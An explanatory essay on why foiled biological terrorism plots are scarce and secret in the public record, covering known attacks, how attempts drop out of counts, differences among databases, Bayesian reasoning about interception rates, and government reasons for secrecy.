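# Foiled biological terrorism: why the evidence is scarce and secret, and how risk is assessed without it

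## Biological terrorism and its short public record

Biological terrorism is the use, or attempted use, of disease-causing organisms or biological toxins by people outside government who want to harm or frighten others for a cause. It appears rare in the public record. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in autumn 2001, which killed five people. Governments have since spent heavily to prevent another attack. The United States alone had authorized $57 billion for biological defence between the letters and early 2009, according to Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*.

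The public record of attacks leaves out a good deal, because police and intelligence services stop some plots before anyone is hurt and others fail on their own. Nobody outside government can say how many such plots there have been.

### What counts

Official definitions tend to start from the release of something harmful. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, defines bioterrorism on its web page *Bioterrorism* as the intentional release of biological agents or toxins to harm people, animals or plants, with the aim of intimidating or coercing a government or a population for political or social ends. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, also require a release, against civilians and for political, religious or other ideological reasons. Taken literally, both definitions exclude plots that the police break up in time, so they can't be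 used to count them. Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, used a broader scope that included conspiracies, efforts to acquire an agent, possession, threats, actual use and hoaxes. For counting foiled plots, the best definition of an attempt is narrower than Tucker's list. It covers any real effort to acquire or use a biological weapon, whatever the outcome, but excludes talk and hoaxes.

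State biological weapons programmes are a separate matter from terrorism, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans them. The distinction is less clear when a state supports a terrorist group. Many researchers group biological cases with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones as CBRN events. According to *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, one large CBRN database includes groups that received materials or training from a state, provided the state was not directing the operation. This rule has hardly mattered for biological weapons so far. Leitenberg found no evidence that any state programme had ever helped terrorists develop or produce them.

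Motive separates terrorism from ordinary crime. Someone who poisons a relative for an inheritance is a murderer, not a terrorist, even if the poison is a biological agent. Tucker found that criminal attacks with biological agents killed 29 people between 1960 and 1999, while terrorist attacks killed none. But motive often becomes known late or never. In October 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reported that a federal grand jury had indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing a biological toxin. Whether the case belongs in a history of terrorism depends on what he wanted the toxin for, which a possession charge does not establish.

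Accidents can look like attacks, and governments sometimes have reasons to pass them off as something else. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed bad food, and Barras and Greub (2014) point out in *History of biological warfare and bioterrorism* that officials did not admit the cause was military for thirteen years.

Hoaxes are by far the most common of these related incidents. The FBI used to open about a dozen CBRN investigations a year. It opened 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998, and Tucker reports that 80% of the incidents were hoaxes. Part of the rise followed the February 1998 arrest of a microbiologist with white-supremacist links who had allegedly threatened to release anthrax in Las Vegas. The material turned out to be a harmless veterinary vaccine strain, but the news coverage gave other people the idea of making anthrax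 threats. Biological threats cause fear easily. *Biological warfare, bioterrorism, and biocrime*, a medical review, rates a successful attack as not very likely but expects that even one with few casualties would have a large impact.

### The known attacks

The list of serious cases is short enough to give in full. Leitenberg's has four entries.

In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement, which had a commune in Oregon, caused an outbreak of food poisoning among restaurant customers in the town of The Dalles, hoping to influence a local election. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that 751 people fell ill and 45 were hospitalized. Nobody died, and the attackers seem to have wanted to keep people at home for a few days, not to kill them.

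The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo is notorious for releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, which killed 12 people by Tucker's count. Before that, it had tried biological weapons. Leitenberg dates the effort to 1990–1993, and Tucker counts ten separate attacks on urban targets, all of which failed. The outside world learned about the biological attacks only after police investigated the subway attack.

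Al-Qaida began work on a biological weapon in Afghanistan in 1997. Leitenberg calls the work extremely incompetent and says it had barely got past early speculation when an allied military team raided the site in December 2001. No sign had emerged by 2009 that the group had resumed the work.

The anthrax letters are the deadliest case, and there has been no anthrax attack since. In September and October 2001, within weeks of the attacks on New York and Washington, somebody posted anthrax spores to several news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill. Five died, six recovered from the inhaled form and eleven had the much less dangerous skin form, according to Mauroni (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*. Mauroni, who worked in the Pentagon at the time, recalls that suspicion fell at first on al-Qaida. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a scientist who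 had spent 27 years at the US Army's own infectious-disease laboratory. Ivins had died a few days earlier, so no court tested the case, though Leitenberg thought it almost certain that the culprit was a trained American scientist. The attack fits poorly in the category of terrorism because it came from inside a government laboratory, involved no terrorist organisation and served a cause, if any, that remains unclear.

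The other recorded incidents are smaller and stranger than these four. Turner and colleagues mention a 1972 attempt in Chicago by the group R.I.S.E. Olvera adds two attempts with poisoned letters and a release of fruit flies aimed at Californian crops. A strict definition would exclude the fruit flies because they are not a disease. Researchers have had little to work with, which has limited the literature. McCann (2024), in *Outbreak*, notes that only a few empirical studies of biological terrorism exist, and that many of those treat the whole CBRN group together.

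### How an attempt can end

An attempt is *completed* when it has its intended immediate effect, as the anthrax letters did. The Rajneeshees also completed theirs, although it did not win them the election. An attempt has *failed* when its perpetrators carry it out without achieving that effect. Aum's ten attacks are the standard example.

An *abandoned* attempt is one that the plotters themselves give up. Clear examples are hard to find because people who drop a plan seldom announce it. One known example comes from the Rajneeshees. Former members told investigators that the restaurant poisonings were a trial run for election day that November, but the group never carried out the larger plan. Without the trial run, there would probably have been no investigation, and the larger plan would have remained unknown.

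A *foiled* attempt is one stopped by someone other than the plotters. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat caught a doctor at a toll plaza with illegal weapons and other suspicious items in the car, and arrested two more men the same day. In May 2026, the country's National Investigation Agency charged all three with planning a mass poisoning on behalf of Islamic State, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). The charges are the prosecution's account and do not establish guilt.

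The cases do not fit these labels neatly. Al-Qaida's project counts as foiled because soldiers ended it, but it had made no real progress in four years and might well have failed or been abandoned without the raid. An interception proves that somebody was trying, but not that an attack would otherwise have happened, so counting every foiled plot as an attack averted will overstate the danger, perhaps by a lot.

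### Rates, priors and evidence

Reasoning from a record this thin takes a few ideas from probability, none of them difficult.

A *rate* is a number of events per unit of time. UIA, the Union of International Associations, lists 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 in its online encyclopedia, or 0.66 a year. Olvera counts a single fatal attack since the 1980s, or roughly 0.02 a year. The second rate is about a thirtieth of the first, mostly because UIA counts every attack and Olvera only fatal ones. The sources also differ on deaths, with UIA counting nine, four more than the anthrax letters caused. A rate is only an average, so events with a rate of one per decade will sometimes be twenty years apart.

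The *base rate* is how often a kind of event happens, per year or per person, before anything is known about the particular case. It matters because the same piece of evidence can mean very different things against different base rates. Take a letter full of white powder that arrives at an office. Four in five of the FBI's CBRN incidents in the late 1990s were hoaxes, so suppose, generously, that one such letter in five is genuine. That 20% is the *prior*, the probability before any test. Now suppose a quick test comes up positive for 90% of genuine letters and for 5% of harmless ones (both figures are invented). A positive result is then 18 times as probable if the letter is genuine as if it is not. That number, 18, is the *likelihood ratio*, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over its rival. With probabilities written as odds, the rest is a single multiplication:

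posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 18 gives odds of 18 to 4, or a probability of about 82%. This is the *posterior*, the probability after taking the evidence into account. But Mauroni recalls that reports of white powder were rampant in the months after the anthrax letters. If only one letter in a thousand was genuine by then, the same positive test result would give a posterior of just under 2%.

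If the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior probability equals the prior.

### Two worlds with the same record

That last case is close to the situation with biological terrorism. Imagine a world in which terrorists make one attempt every ten years and nobody ever stops them. Imagine another in which they make twenty attempts every ten years and the authorities stop 95% of them. The share of attempts that somebody stops before an attack is the *interception rate*, *f*. If every attempt that gets through produces an attack, then

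attacks per year = attempts per year × (1 − *f*)

and both worlds have one attack every ten years. Someone who sees only the attacks has no way to tell the worlds apart, however long the record runs, because any given history of attacks is equally probable in both. (A third world would fit as well, with many attempts and few interceptions, where nearly everything fails by itself as Aum's attacks did.)

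This partly explains an old disagreement. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001) described two camps that drew opposite conclusions from the same history. One held that a mass-casualty attack was only a matter of time, and the other that the record gave no grounds for concern. Later events have not settled the disagreement. In 2005 Bill Frist, then a US senator, called a biological attack within ten years inevitable, but no fatal attack occurred in that time. Sceptics can take that as a refutation, while those who share Frist's view can reply that the defences worked.

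The sceptics also have arguments that do not depend on the number of attacks. The laboratory practitioners whom Olvera interviewed hold that biological weapons are hard to make and poorly suited to what terrorists want, so nearly anyone with a practical aim will prefer a bomb or a gun. Leitenberg adds that the groups known to have tried had not mastered elementary microbiology. If both are right, attempts should be rare, and it is fair to start with a prior that favours a low number. These arguments are weaker evidence about how many people have tried and been caught early, because an incompetent plotter can still make a real attempt. Leitenberg could also judge only the groups that had come to public notice.

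The difference between the two worlds matters when budgets are cut. If cuts reduced the interception rate in the busier world from 95% to 80%, attacks there would rise from one every ten years to four. In the quieter world, where the authorities were stopping nothing, the same cuts would lead to no additional attacks.

Counting foiled plots could in principle distinguish the two worlds, because the busier one has nineteen every ten years and the quieter one has none. This depends on *visibility*, *v*, the probability that an attempt becomes publicly known. If newspapers reported half of all foiled plots, they would report nine or ten a decade in the busier world, and few people would mistake it for the quieter one. If they reported one in twenty, they would report about one a decade. The arrests in Gujarat would count as one such plot, assuming that the charges hold up, but estimating whether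 there were two plots in that decade or twenty requires knowing *v*.

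## How attempts drop out of the public record

An attempt enters a published count only after passing a series of filters. Somebody other than the plotters has to notice it. An official has to record it, usually as a criminal charge, a journalist has to write about it, and a researcher has to find the article and decide that the case fits the rules of a database. Visibility is the probability of getting through all of these, so it is a product:

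*v* = P(noticed) × P(recorded, if noticed) × P(reported, if recorded) × P(counted, if reported)

If each of the four filters lets through 70% of cases, *v* is 24%. About three quarters of attempts are then missing from the public record, even though no single filter is very strict.

Different kinds of attempt have very different values of *v*. The anthrax letters passed every filter within weeks because people died. An attempt that the plotters gave up after a month may never have reached the first filter. The published record therefore leans towards attempts that hurt somebody or ended in court, which distorts the apparent interception rate as well as the total. In the busier of the two imaginary worlds, if newspapers report every attack but only one foiled plot in twenty, the record will show about one attack and one foiled plot per decade. Taken at face value, that record implies an interception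 rate of about 50%, when the true rate is 95%.

### Attempts that nobody notices

An abandoned attempt usually leaves no public record because it hurts nobody, leads to no arrest, and is known only to people with good reason to keep quiet. Those that do surface tend to come out because the same people did something else that drew investigators, as happened with the Rajneeshees' plan for election day. The missing cases make attempts look rarer than they are and plotters look more determined, since those who lost interest are mostly absent from the record.

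Failed attempts can disappear just as completely, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks did until 1995. The attacks were over by 1993, according to Leitenberg, and at the time nobody outside the cult recognised any of them as biological attacks. That summer, people living near one of the cult's buildings in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Local officials took a sample of fluid, but nobody had fallen ill and the matter went no further. Police raided the cult's premises two days after the subway attack of March 1995, and the biological work came to light through the searches and through what arrested members told investigators and the courts. Laboratory tests between 1999 and 2001 on the stored 1993 sample found anthrax bacteria of a harmless vaccine strain.

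A careful researcher listing biological attacks at the start of 1995 would have found none by Aum Shinrikyo, but by 1999 Tucker could count ten. Because attacks can take years to become public, any count is least complete for the most recent years, and an apparent fall in attempts at the end of a series may only reflect cases that have not yet come to light.

The ten failures also became known because the cult later attacked with nerve gas, and they might well have stayed unknown otherwise. Failed attempts enter the public record largely when the group goes on to do something worse, so the record tends to miss small groups that tried once, failed and gave up. Nobody knows how many such groups there have been. Aum's history shows that failed attempts can go almost unnoticed, even when a large organisation makes them repeatedly in a major city. But it is a single case and gives no reason to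 think that there are many more like it.

### Attempts that somebody stops early

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied catastrophic terrorism for the Department of Defense. *Rare Events* (2009), its report, describes such an attack as the end of a chain of developments, each more likely than the attack itself, that together create the intent, capability and opportunity. The authorities can intervene at many points along the chain, from social policy that keeps people from becoming radical to the arrest of someone about to act.

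The earlier police step in, the less evidence there is of an attempt. JASON illustrated the difficulty with a grandson who is deep in debt and has a rich grandmother. He has a motive to kill her, but he has no intent until he decides to do it. Police who intervene early often know only about the motive. They may be right that the person was heading towards a biological attack and still have no evidence that a court or a cautious researcher would accept as an attempt rather than talk. Intelligence services also keep some of the stronger cases secret to protect their sources and methods. Early intervention and secrecy both lower the count of foiled plots, but an investigation can also raise it by pushing someone from talk into a plot that he would never have begun alone. Such cases tend to reach court and the newspapers.

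Early interception also affects what kind of plotter the public hears about. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, collects several studies of terrorists who act alone. In one study, 26% had divulged specific intentions beforehand, and in another, 21% had shared some details of the planned attack. A third study used a looser definition of disclosure and found it in 76%. People who talk about their plans are easier to stop, so the foiled plots on record probably overrepresent careless people.

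Leitenberg argues that the groups known to have attempted biological attacks were incompetent. This may be because most groups that try are incompetent, or because incompetent groups are more likely to be caught. The second explanation doesn't fit Aum, whose biological attacks failed even though nobody interfered with them.

### What prosecutors charge

Once police have a suspect, the public record usually lists the case under the name of an offence, which can hide what the case was about. On 10 September 2026, police in Hastings, Michigan, began investigating a complaint about contamination with ricin, a biological toxin. CBS News' *Health officials confirm presence of ricin at Southwest Michigan apartment complex* (2026) reported that the local health department confirmed it was ricin two days later. Delaney's *Arrest made in ricin exposure case in Hastings* (2026) reported that many residents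 had to leave their apartment buildings and that the incident disrupted a hospital emergency room.

The county prosecutor charged a local man with unlawful possession or use of a harmful device causing property damage, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The charge is an allegation and does not require a political motive. Someone searching court records for terrorism or biological weapons would not find the case, because the title of the charge mentions neither. The case became widely known because of the evacuation. If the police had found the same substance in a drawer, it might have received a paragraph in a local paper or no coverage at all.

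The federal government does not necessarily hear about every local case. In a 2022 report quoted by Righetti, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security stated that there is "no mandatory incident reporting requirement" for apparently ideologically motivated crime that state, local, tribal or territorial authorities handle themselves. A plot can therefore be missing from national figures even if nobody decided to keep it secret.

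This affects how far official numbers can be trusted, because even the federal government may not have a complete count of such crimes, secret or otherwise. But the statement covers all ideological crime, including vandalism, and a dangerous toxin gives local police a strong reason to call for help. Delaney reports that the Hastings police began coordinating with the FBI early in their investigation. Cases that end before there is a hazardous substance to deal with probably go uncounted most often.

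Counts of terrorist attempts can also be wrong because cases are misclassified by motive. A prosecutor who can prove possession of a toxin has little need to prove what it was for, and may leave out ideology because it complicates the trial. A terrorist attempt then looks like an ordinary crime. Conversely, a case with "biological weapons" in the name of the charge can look like terrorism even if the defendant had a private grudge or no plan at all. The first error lowers the count and the second raises it, and no published figures show which is larger.

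### What reaches a court

A trial leaves the best public evidence. *Akron Man Sentenced to Six Years in Prison for Possessing Ricin*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, reports that a court convicted a 58-year-old of possessing a toxin for use as a weapon, possessing ricin and twice making false statements to FBI agents. Witnesses testified and the defence could challenge them, so a researcher has much stronger evidence than an official's word that a plot existed.

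Many cases never reach trial. Some suspects die first, as Bruce Ivins did. Others leave the country or are found unfit to stand trial, and prosecutors sometimes drop a charge rather than reveal how they obtained the evidence. A count based on prosecutions misses all of these cases. It also overrepresents countries with open courts and a press that covers them.

Prosecutions can also add false cases to the record. A researcher who enters a case when charges are announced has to correct the entry if the jury acquits two years later, but may miss the verdict because acquittals often get less coverage than arrests.

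The Ohio ricin indictment of October 2026 is a good example of a case that became public. One count falls under the federal prohibitions on biological weapons, and the other is for possessing a toxin as a "restricted person", someone the law bars from having it. Salley (2026), in *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*, adds that the defendant was previously convicted for his part in an attempt to blow up a road bridge in northeast Ohio. He faces up to 15 years in prison. The indictment is an allegation, and he is presumed innocent unless the government proves its case.

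Several features made this case easy to notice. The suspect is alive and in custody, under a legal system that publishes its indictments. The charge includes the words "biological weapons", and the US Attorney and the local head of the FBI announced it themselves. Editors could put his earlier conviction in the headline, as WHIO did in *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026), and the same charge against a man with no record would have been less of a story. These features have little to do with how dangerous the alleged conduct was.

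The announcement also left out nearly everything an analyst would want to know. Salley reports no target, plan or motive, and does not say how investigators found the ricin. One of the two lawyers on the case comes from the Justice Department's counterterrorism section, which may mean the government sees the case as terrorism-related, or may only reflect the defendant's past. If the case ends in a guilty plea to possession, the motive may never become public.

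### What the newspapers report

Press coverage depends heavily on who the target is. In 2013 a federal grand jury indicted a Mississippi man over ricin letters to President Obama, a senator and a state judge. The outlets that covered the story included WUSF (2013), a public radio station in Florida. Few biological incidents are as visible as an attack by post on a president, because the letter reveals the attempt and the recipient's staff have every reason to report it.

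Hoaxes are also highly visible. Associated Press' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026) reported in November that federal authorities had charged an Oklahoma man with sending white powder to public officials before the elections of 2024 and 2026. The letters that laboratories had finished testing contained yeast or flour. If the charges are right, one person with no biological agent caused hundreds of visible incidents, while Aum's ten real attacks caused none.

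People who follow the subject through the news will think biological incidents are common, because hoaxes are designed to get attention, but will think real attempts are rarer than they are. Counting hoaxes and real attempts together does not correct these errors, because the total mostly reflects how many people send powder through the post.

Newspapers also get things wrong. Early reports often rely on a field test that a laboratory later contradicts, or on an anonymous official with an interest in making a plot sound serious. Ackerman and Pinson (2022), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, note that datasets built from public sources rarely explain how credible those sources are. They propose scoring credibility separately for each source, each case and each variable within a case. Without such scores, a false report is given the same weight as a conviction. The scores would also let a researcher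 keep a case in which the arrest is certain but the motive is a guess, and exclude it from any analysis that depends on motive.

### What the databases count

Finally, an attempt can drop out because it doesn't meet the inclusion rules of whoever compiles the list. The three most important collections for this subject differ because they were designed to count different things.

START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the largest list of terrorist attacks, the Global Terrorism Database. Its *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) describes more than 200,000 records of attacks since 1970. The database includes a plot only if the attackers had at least set out to execute it, not if they had only planned it or acquired materials. It can therefore include failed attacks, but it excludes abandoned plots and most foiled ones. Al-Qaida's project in Afghanistan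 is excluded because it never produced an attack. For the same reason, Righetti warns that forecasts based on such lists may be too low.

To find attacks it has missed, START compares its data with other sources and then researches any event that meets its criteria, according to an older edition of the codebook. This method can find only attacks that another source already lists. The database can also miss many attacks that researchers know about. The ETLO, a separatist group, carried out almost two dozen chemical attacks in the late 1990s, but the database has listed only one for the group.

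The University of Maryland also has a database of CBRN events involving violent non-state actors (terrorists and other armed groups or individuals outside government). It covers efforts to obtain a weapon as well as attacks, so it is much better suited to studying foiled plots. It records 593 events between 1990 and 2024, with 106 variables, according to START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*. Its compilers use only publicly available material, so any attempt that the earlier filters kept out of the public record is missing here too. Outsiders can search it online, but the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* shows only some of the variables, and people have to request the full data.

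Cases without an ideological motive may be recorded elsewhere, since a University of Maryland report (2025) lists a separate database for criminal CBRN events in its contents. This is a sensible way to organise the data, but an uncertain judgement about motive can then remove a case from the terrorism figures.

Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* is a set of case histories covering the twentieth century. Righetti takes from it 14 cases of terrorists who were interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom acquired one. Case histories leave room to weigh conflicting accounts and explain why a famous story is probably false, which a spreadsheet row does not. But the set is small and stops at the end of the century.

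The resulting counts differ widely:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Biological cases | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIA | Terrorist attacks | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.66 |
| Maryland events, in Righetti | Attempts to obtain a weapon | 1990–2024 | 130 | 3.7 |
| Maryland events, individuals only, in Righetti | Attempts to obtain a weapon | 1990–2024 | 48 | 1.4 |
| Maryland data on people, in Righetti | People pursuing biological agents | 1993–2024 | 13 | 0.4 |
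| Carus, in Righetti | Terrorists interested in a weapon | 1900s | 14 | 0.14 |

The highest rate is about 26 times the lowest. Some of the difference may reflect a real growth in interest in biological weapons after 1990. But newspapers have also become far easier to search since then, and news of an arrest in a provincial town in 1935 had little chance of reaching a researcher in Washington. Recorded cases can therefore rise because *v* rises, even if terrorists' behavior doesn't change.

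The most puzzling pair of numbers is 130 and 13, because Righetti draws both from Maryland's data. The 130 are the attempts involving biological agents, out of 581 attempts to obtain CBRN weapons, a total slightly below START's own 593 events. Many of the 130 were the work of groups, and counting only individuals leaves 48. The count of 13 also starts in 1993 instead of 1990, but those three years can hardly explain much of the difference.

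Most of the remaining gap probably comes from counting people instead of events. Righetti describes the 13 as instances of people pursuing biological agents, and adds that about half of these people appear to have a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The 13 may well come from START's companion database of individuals, which records education and experience, details that the event database is less likely to include. If so, a case counts only when public sources have identified the person and given some information about their background. An event with an unnamed suspect would be left out, and several attempts by one person would count only once.

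The two numbers suit different questions. The 130 comes closer to showing how often terrorists of any kind have tried to get a biological weapon, although it will include some thinly documented cases. The 13 is more useful for studying what sort of individual tries, and Righetti uses it this way to estimate how many people might want to start an epidemic. Quoting either as the number of biological plots is misleading without the rule used to count them.

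The same filters distort success rates. In 26 of the 130 biological attempts in the Maryland data, or 20%, the perpetrators obtained a weapon. Righetti suspects that databases like this overrepresent successes because they are easier to observe. If a successful acquisition were twice as likely to become public as an unsuccessful one, the true rate would be about 11%. The recorded rate in Carus's cases is 57%, perhaps because terrorists who obtain nothing rarely leave enough evidence for a case history.

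Even if a jury convicts, how the Ohio case is recorded would depend on the collection. It does not qualify for the Global Terrorism Database, because prosecutors have not alleged an attack. Maryland's coders could classify it as a terrorist event if they find evidence of an ideological motive, and otherwise presumably as a criminal one. Someone writing case histories would probably wait for the trial.

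### Eight ricin cases, or hundreds

Righetti offers a comparison, for ricin in the United States, that suggests how much all the filters remove together. Wikipedia lists about eight public incidents in the twenty-first century, or 0.3 a year. But some of the specialists Righetti consulted felt strongly that the true "intention rate" is more than ten a year, over thirty times as high. If they are right, only about 3% of cases would be publicly known, and hundreds since 2000 would be missing from the record.

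The comparison is weaker than it looks. The higher figure is the opinion of unnamed experts, given without data that anyone could check. They may have seen files that the public has not, or they may be generalising from a few memorable cases. The figure also counts intentions rather than attempts, and a list of incidents is not meant to include people who think about ricin but never act. If only one in five of those intentions led to a real effort, there would be two attempts a year and visibility would be about 15%. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the two rates cannot be compared without some such figure, and nobody has published one.

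The lower figure is also open to doubt, because volunteers compile Wikipedia's list from whatever they happen to notice. A rate of 0.3 a year implies one case about every three years, but the Michigan and Ohio cases came to light within about three weeks of each other in 2026. The timing could be a coincidence, and neither case is proven, but they may be a sign that even public incidents are more frequent than the list implies. The true rate of attempts is probably between the two figures, the higher of which is thirty times the lower.

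Better data collection could narrow that range. JASON warned in 2009 against building models too early at the expense of gathering data carefully, and it recommended that government agencies share their data with each other and with academic researchers. Righetti expects agencies with private information to have more ways to reduce uncertainty about how many people intend such attacks. In 2025, the public figure that Righetti compared with the experts' estimate still came from Wikipedia.

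## Why governments keep foiled plots secret

Government agencies could probably improve on Wikipedia's figure, but they have reasons to keep what they know secret. Most of these are good reasons to hide the details of a plot, such as who informed on it or what the plotters had managed to get, but hardly any justify hiding the number of plots. That number alone would help considerably in distinguishing a world with many plots from one with few.

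Nuclear security officials have the same worries but publish a total anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body linked to the United Nations, has kept the *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* since 1995. It covers incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material escaped official control, for instance through theft or smuggling. Governments report in confidence, and the agency releases totals every year. In its online description of the database, the agency encourages states to include thwarted incidents as well as successful ones.

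### Seven reasons for secrecy

The strongest reason is to protect sources and methods. If police learned of a plot from an informant, revealing how the case began can make the informant useless to them or get the informant killed. A yearly total normally doesn't reveal sources or methods, but a very small one might. If a government reports one foiled plot after ten years of reporting none, a group that had blamed bad luck for its failure now has reason to think it was being watched. Combining several years or several countries removes most of this risk. The IAEA (2025) announced that three of the 147 incidents that states reported in 2024 were likely related to trafficking or malicious use. Because well over a hundred states take part, even a total of three reveals little about sources or methods.

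Intelligence services also trade information on the understanding that the recipient will not pass it on, and a government that breaks such an agreement may get no more tips. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), a manual for the officials who report to the database, has a similar rule that no state should publish another state's data without that state's consent. Such restrictions can keep a case file closed for as long as the foreign partner wishes. They are a weak reason for hiding the total number of cases, since the same governments let the IAEA count their reports in its public statistics.

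A pending trial justifies silence for a while, because publicity can prejudice a jury or warn accomplices who are still free. The IAEA's solution is for states to send minimal facts early, then add the suspects' intentions and the progress of the investigation once these are less sensitive. The manual also warns that police sometimes tell only the judicial authorities about a case, so the official who compiles the reports never hears of it. Trials therefore make the latest year's total too low, but a government can still publish one and correct it later.

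The fear of teaching imitators justifies hiding technical details, and this reason for secrecy, unlike a pending trial, does not expire. Publicity can also prompt imitation without revealing any technical details, as it did in 1998, when anthrax hoaxes followed the Las Vegas arrest. But that publicity told a dramatic story about a named man. An annual count of foiled plots would give imitators far less to copy, and officials who hold press conferences about arrests have weak grounds for objecting to its publication.

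Governments also worry about showing the next plotter where defences are weak. NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry trade publication, reports from IAEA figures that almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993 happened during authorised transport, and that the share was nearly 70% in the past decade. A thief could learn from that breakdown, though the IAEA's director of nuclear security used it to press governments for better protection during transport. A total alone would reveal less. A plotter could not tell even from a total of zero whether the police had missed plots or there had been none to find.

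Avoiding public alarm is a weaker argument for secrecy. Announcing a plot in a particular city could cause panic, which might justify a delay while police make sure the danger has passed. To justify hiding the annual number of foiled plots, officials would have to show that the number frightens people more than rumours and hoaxes already do. They would also be withholding information that voters need to judge whether the government spends too much or too little on biological defence.

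Finally, a case may embarrass the agency involved, perhaps because it ignored a warning, stopped the plot by luck, or employed the suspect. Embarrassment explains some secrecy but does not justify it, and outsiders can seldom detect it because officials can claim they are protecting sources and methods. It is also the reason most likely to affect the total number of foiled plots reported, since a high number could suggest that prevention had failed and a low one could be used to argue for budget cuts.

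### True information that does harm

The argument about imitators describes one kind of *information hazard*, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm directly or help somebody do harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and apply it to biological research. They judge the hazard by how much the information adds to what is already widely available and by who is likely to use it. A few highly skilled adversaries will probably know it already or work it out, so publishing it adds little risk and helps defenders. When there are many unskilled adversaries, publishing even an easy idea can be dangerous, because some of them would never have thought of it.

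Most of the terrorists known to have tried biological weapons were unskilled, so governments have good reason to keep technical details that could teach such people out of public accounts of foiled plots. Publishing the number of plots would do almost no harm, because it would not give anyone an ability they lacked.

Publishing a count of foiled plots could still give somebody the idea of attempting biological terrorism. Lewis and colleagues describe two cases in which apparently benign statements backfired. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that they must think the weapons useful and began its own programme. Much later, American worry about biological terrorism prompted al-Qaida to start one. A high official count might encourage would-be attackers in the same way, although they would also learn from it that people like them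 get caught. The al-Qaida case is a warning about alarming speeches, which governments have made freely while publishing no count.

Lewis and colleagues give as much attention to the harms of secrecy. It can slow emergency responses, lead well-meaning people to cause accidents through ignorance, and prevent defenders from preparing for a danger they have not heard of. Trying to suppress information late can be worse than either openness or early secrecy, because the dispute draws attention to the information and shows which methods experts fear most.

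Their best example began in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, which also meant that few other groups could work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received samples and reported in 2016 that an existing antitoxin did work. Secrecy had made it harder to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than it had seemed. A frightening claim in a classified file can go uncorrected for the same reason, and even fewer people are able to check it.

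### What secrecy does to the evidence

The US government's first formal assessment of bioterrorism risk, in 2006, was classified. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, describes the dispute over this kind of secret work at a new federal biodefence centre. Critics wanted more openness to make the science more rigorous and to reassure other countries. They worried that secrecy would lead foreign governments to doubt US compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention or to start similar programmes, which would increase the threat. Okutani accepts that releasing some of the results would also carry serious risks, and traces the argument back to the Second World War but finds no resolution.

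Researchers outside government often have to invent their data. *A Bayesian decision support system for counteracting activities of terrorist groups* (Shenvi, Bunnin and Smith, 2020) describes a statistical model to help police judge how close a group is to an attack. Because real data on foiled and successful plots are often confidential, the researchers tested the model on four imaginary suspects over ten weeks, using advice from police and details from public cases to make the scenario realistic. The model's warnings rose as the suspects' preparations advanced. This showed that the calculations work properly, but not how often the model would flag innocent people or miss guilty ones, because the imaginary suspects behaved as the researchers expected real ones to.

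Insiders have better material, but each may see only part of it. Agencies limit access to those who need a file for their work, so an analyst can know one group thoroughly without knowing how many similar cases a colleague is handling. JASON reported in 2009 that the options put to decision-makers came from a limited number of people with varying expertise, often with access to classified information. It was unsure whether more sharing would help agencies catch plots. Many people believed that the attacks of September 2001 succeeded because each agency held only part of the relevant information, and JASON thought this might be true but was just as likely to be false. Whether or not sharing helps catch plots, agencies that want a national total have to combine their cases, if only to avoid counting one plot twice.

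Selective release does the most damage to public knowledge, because the agencies that stop plots also choose which successes to announce. If *a* is the share of foiled plots that they announce, then

announced plots = foiled plots × *a*

An agency that foils four plots a year and announces half of them issues two press releases, as does one that foils forty and announces a twentieth. If announcements rise from two to six, the number of foiled plots may have tripled, or the share announced may have. If an agency would announce about two successes a year whatever the true number, those announcements are equally likely in a year with four foiled plots and a year with forty (a likelihood ratio of 1). They show that some plots exist but provide almost no information about how many.

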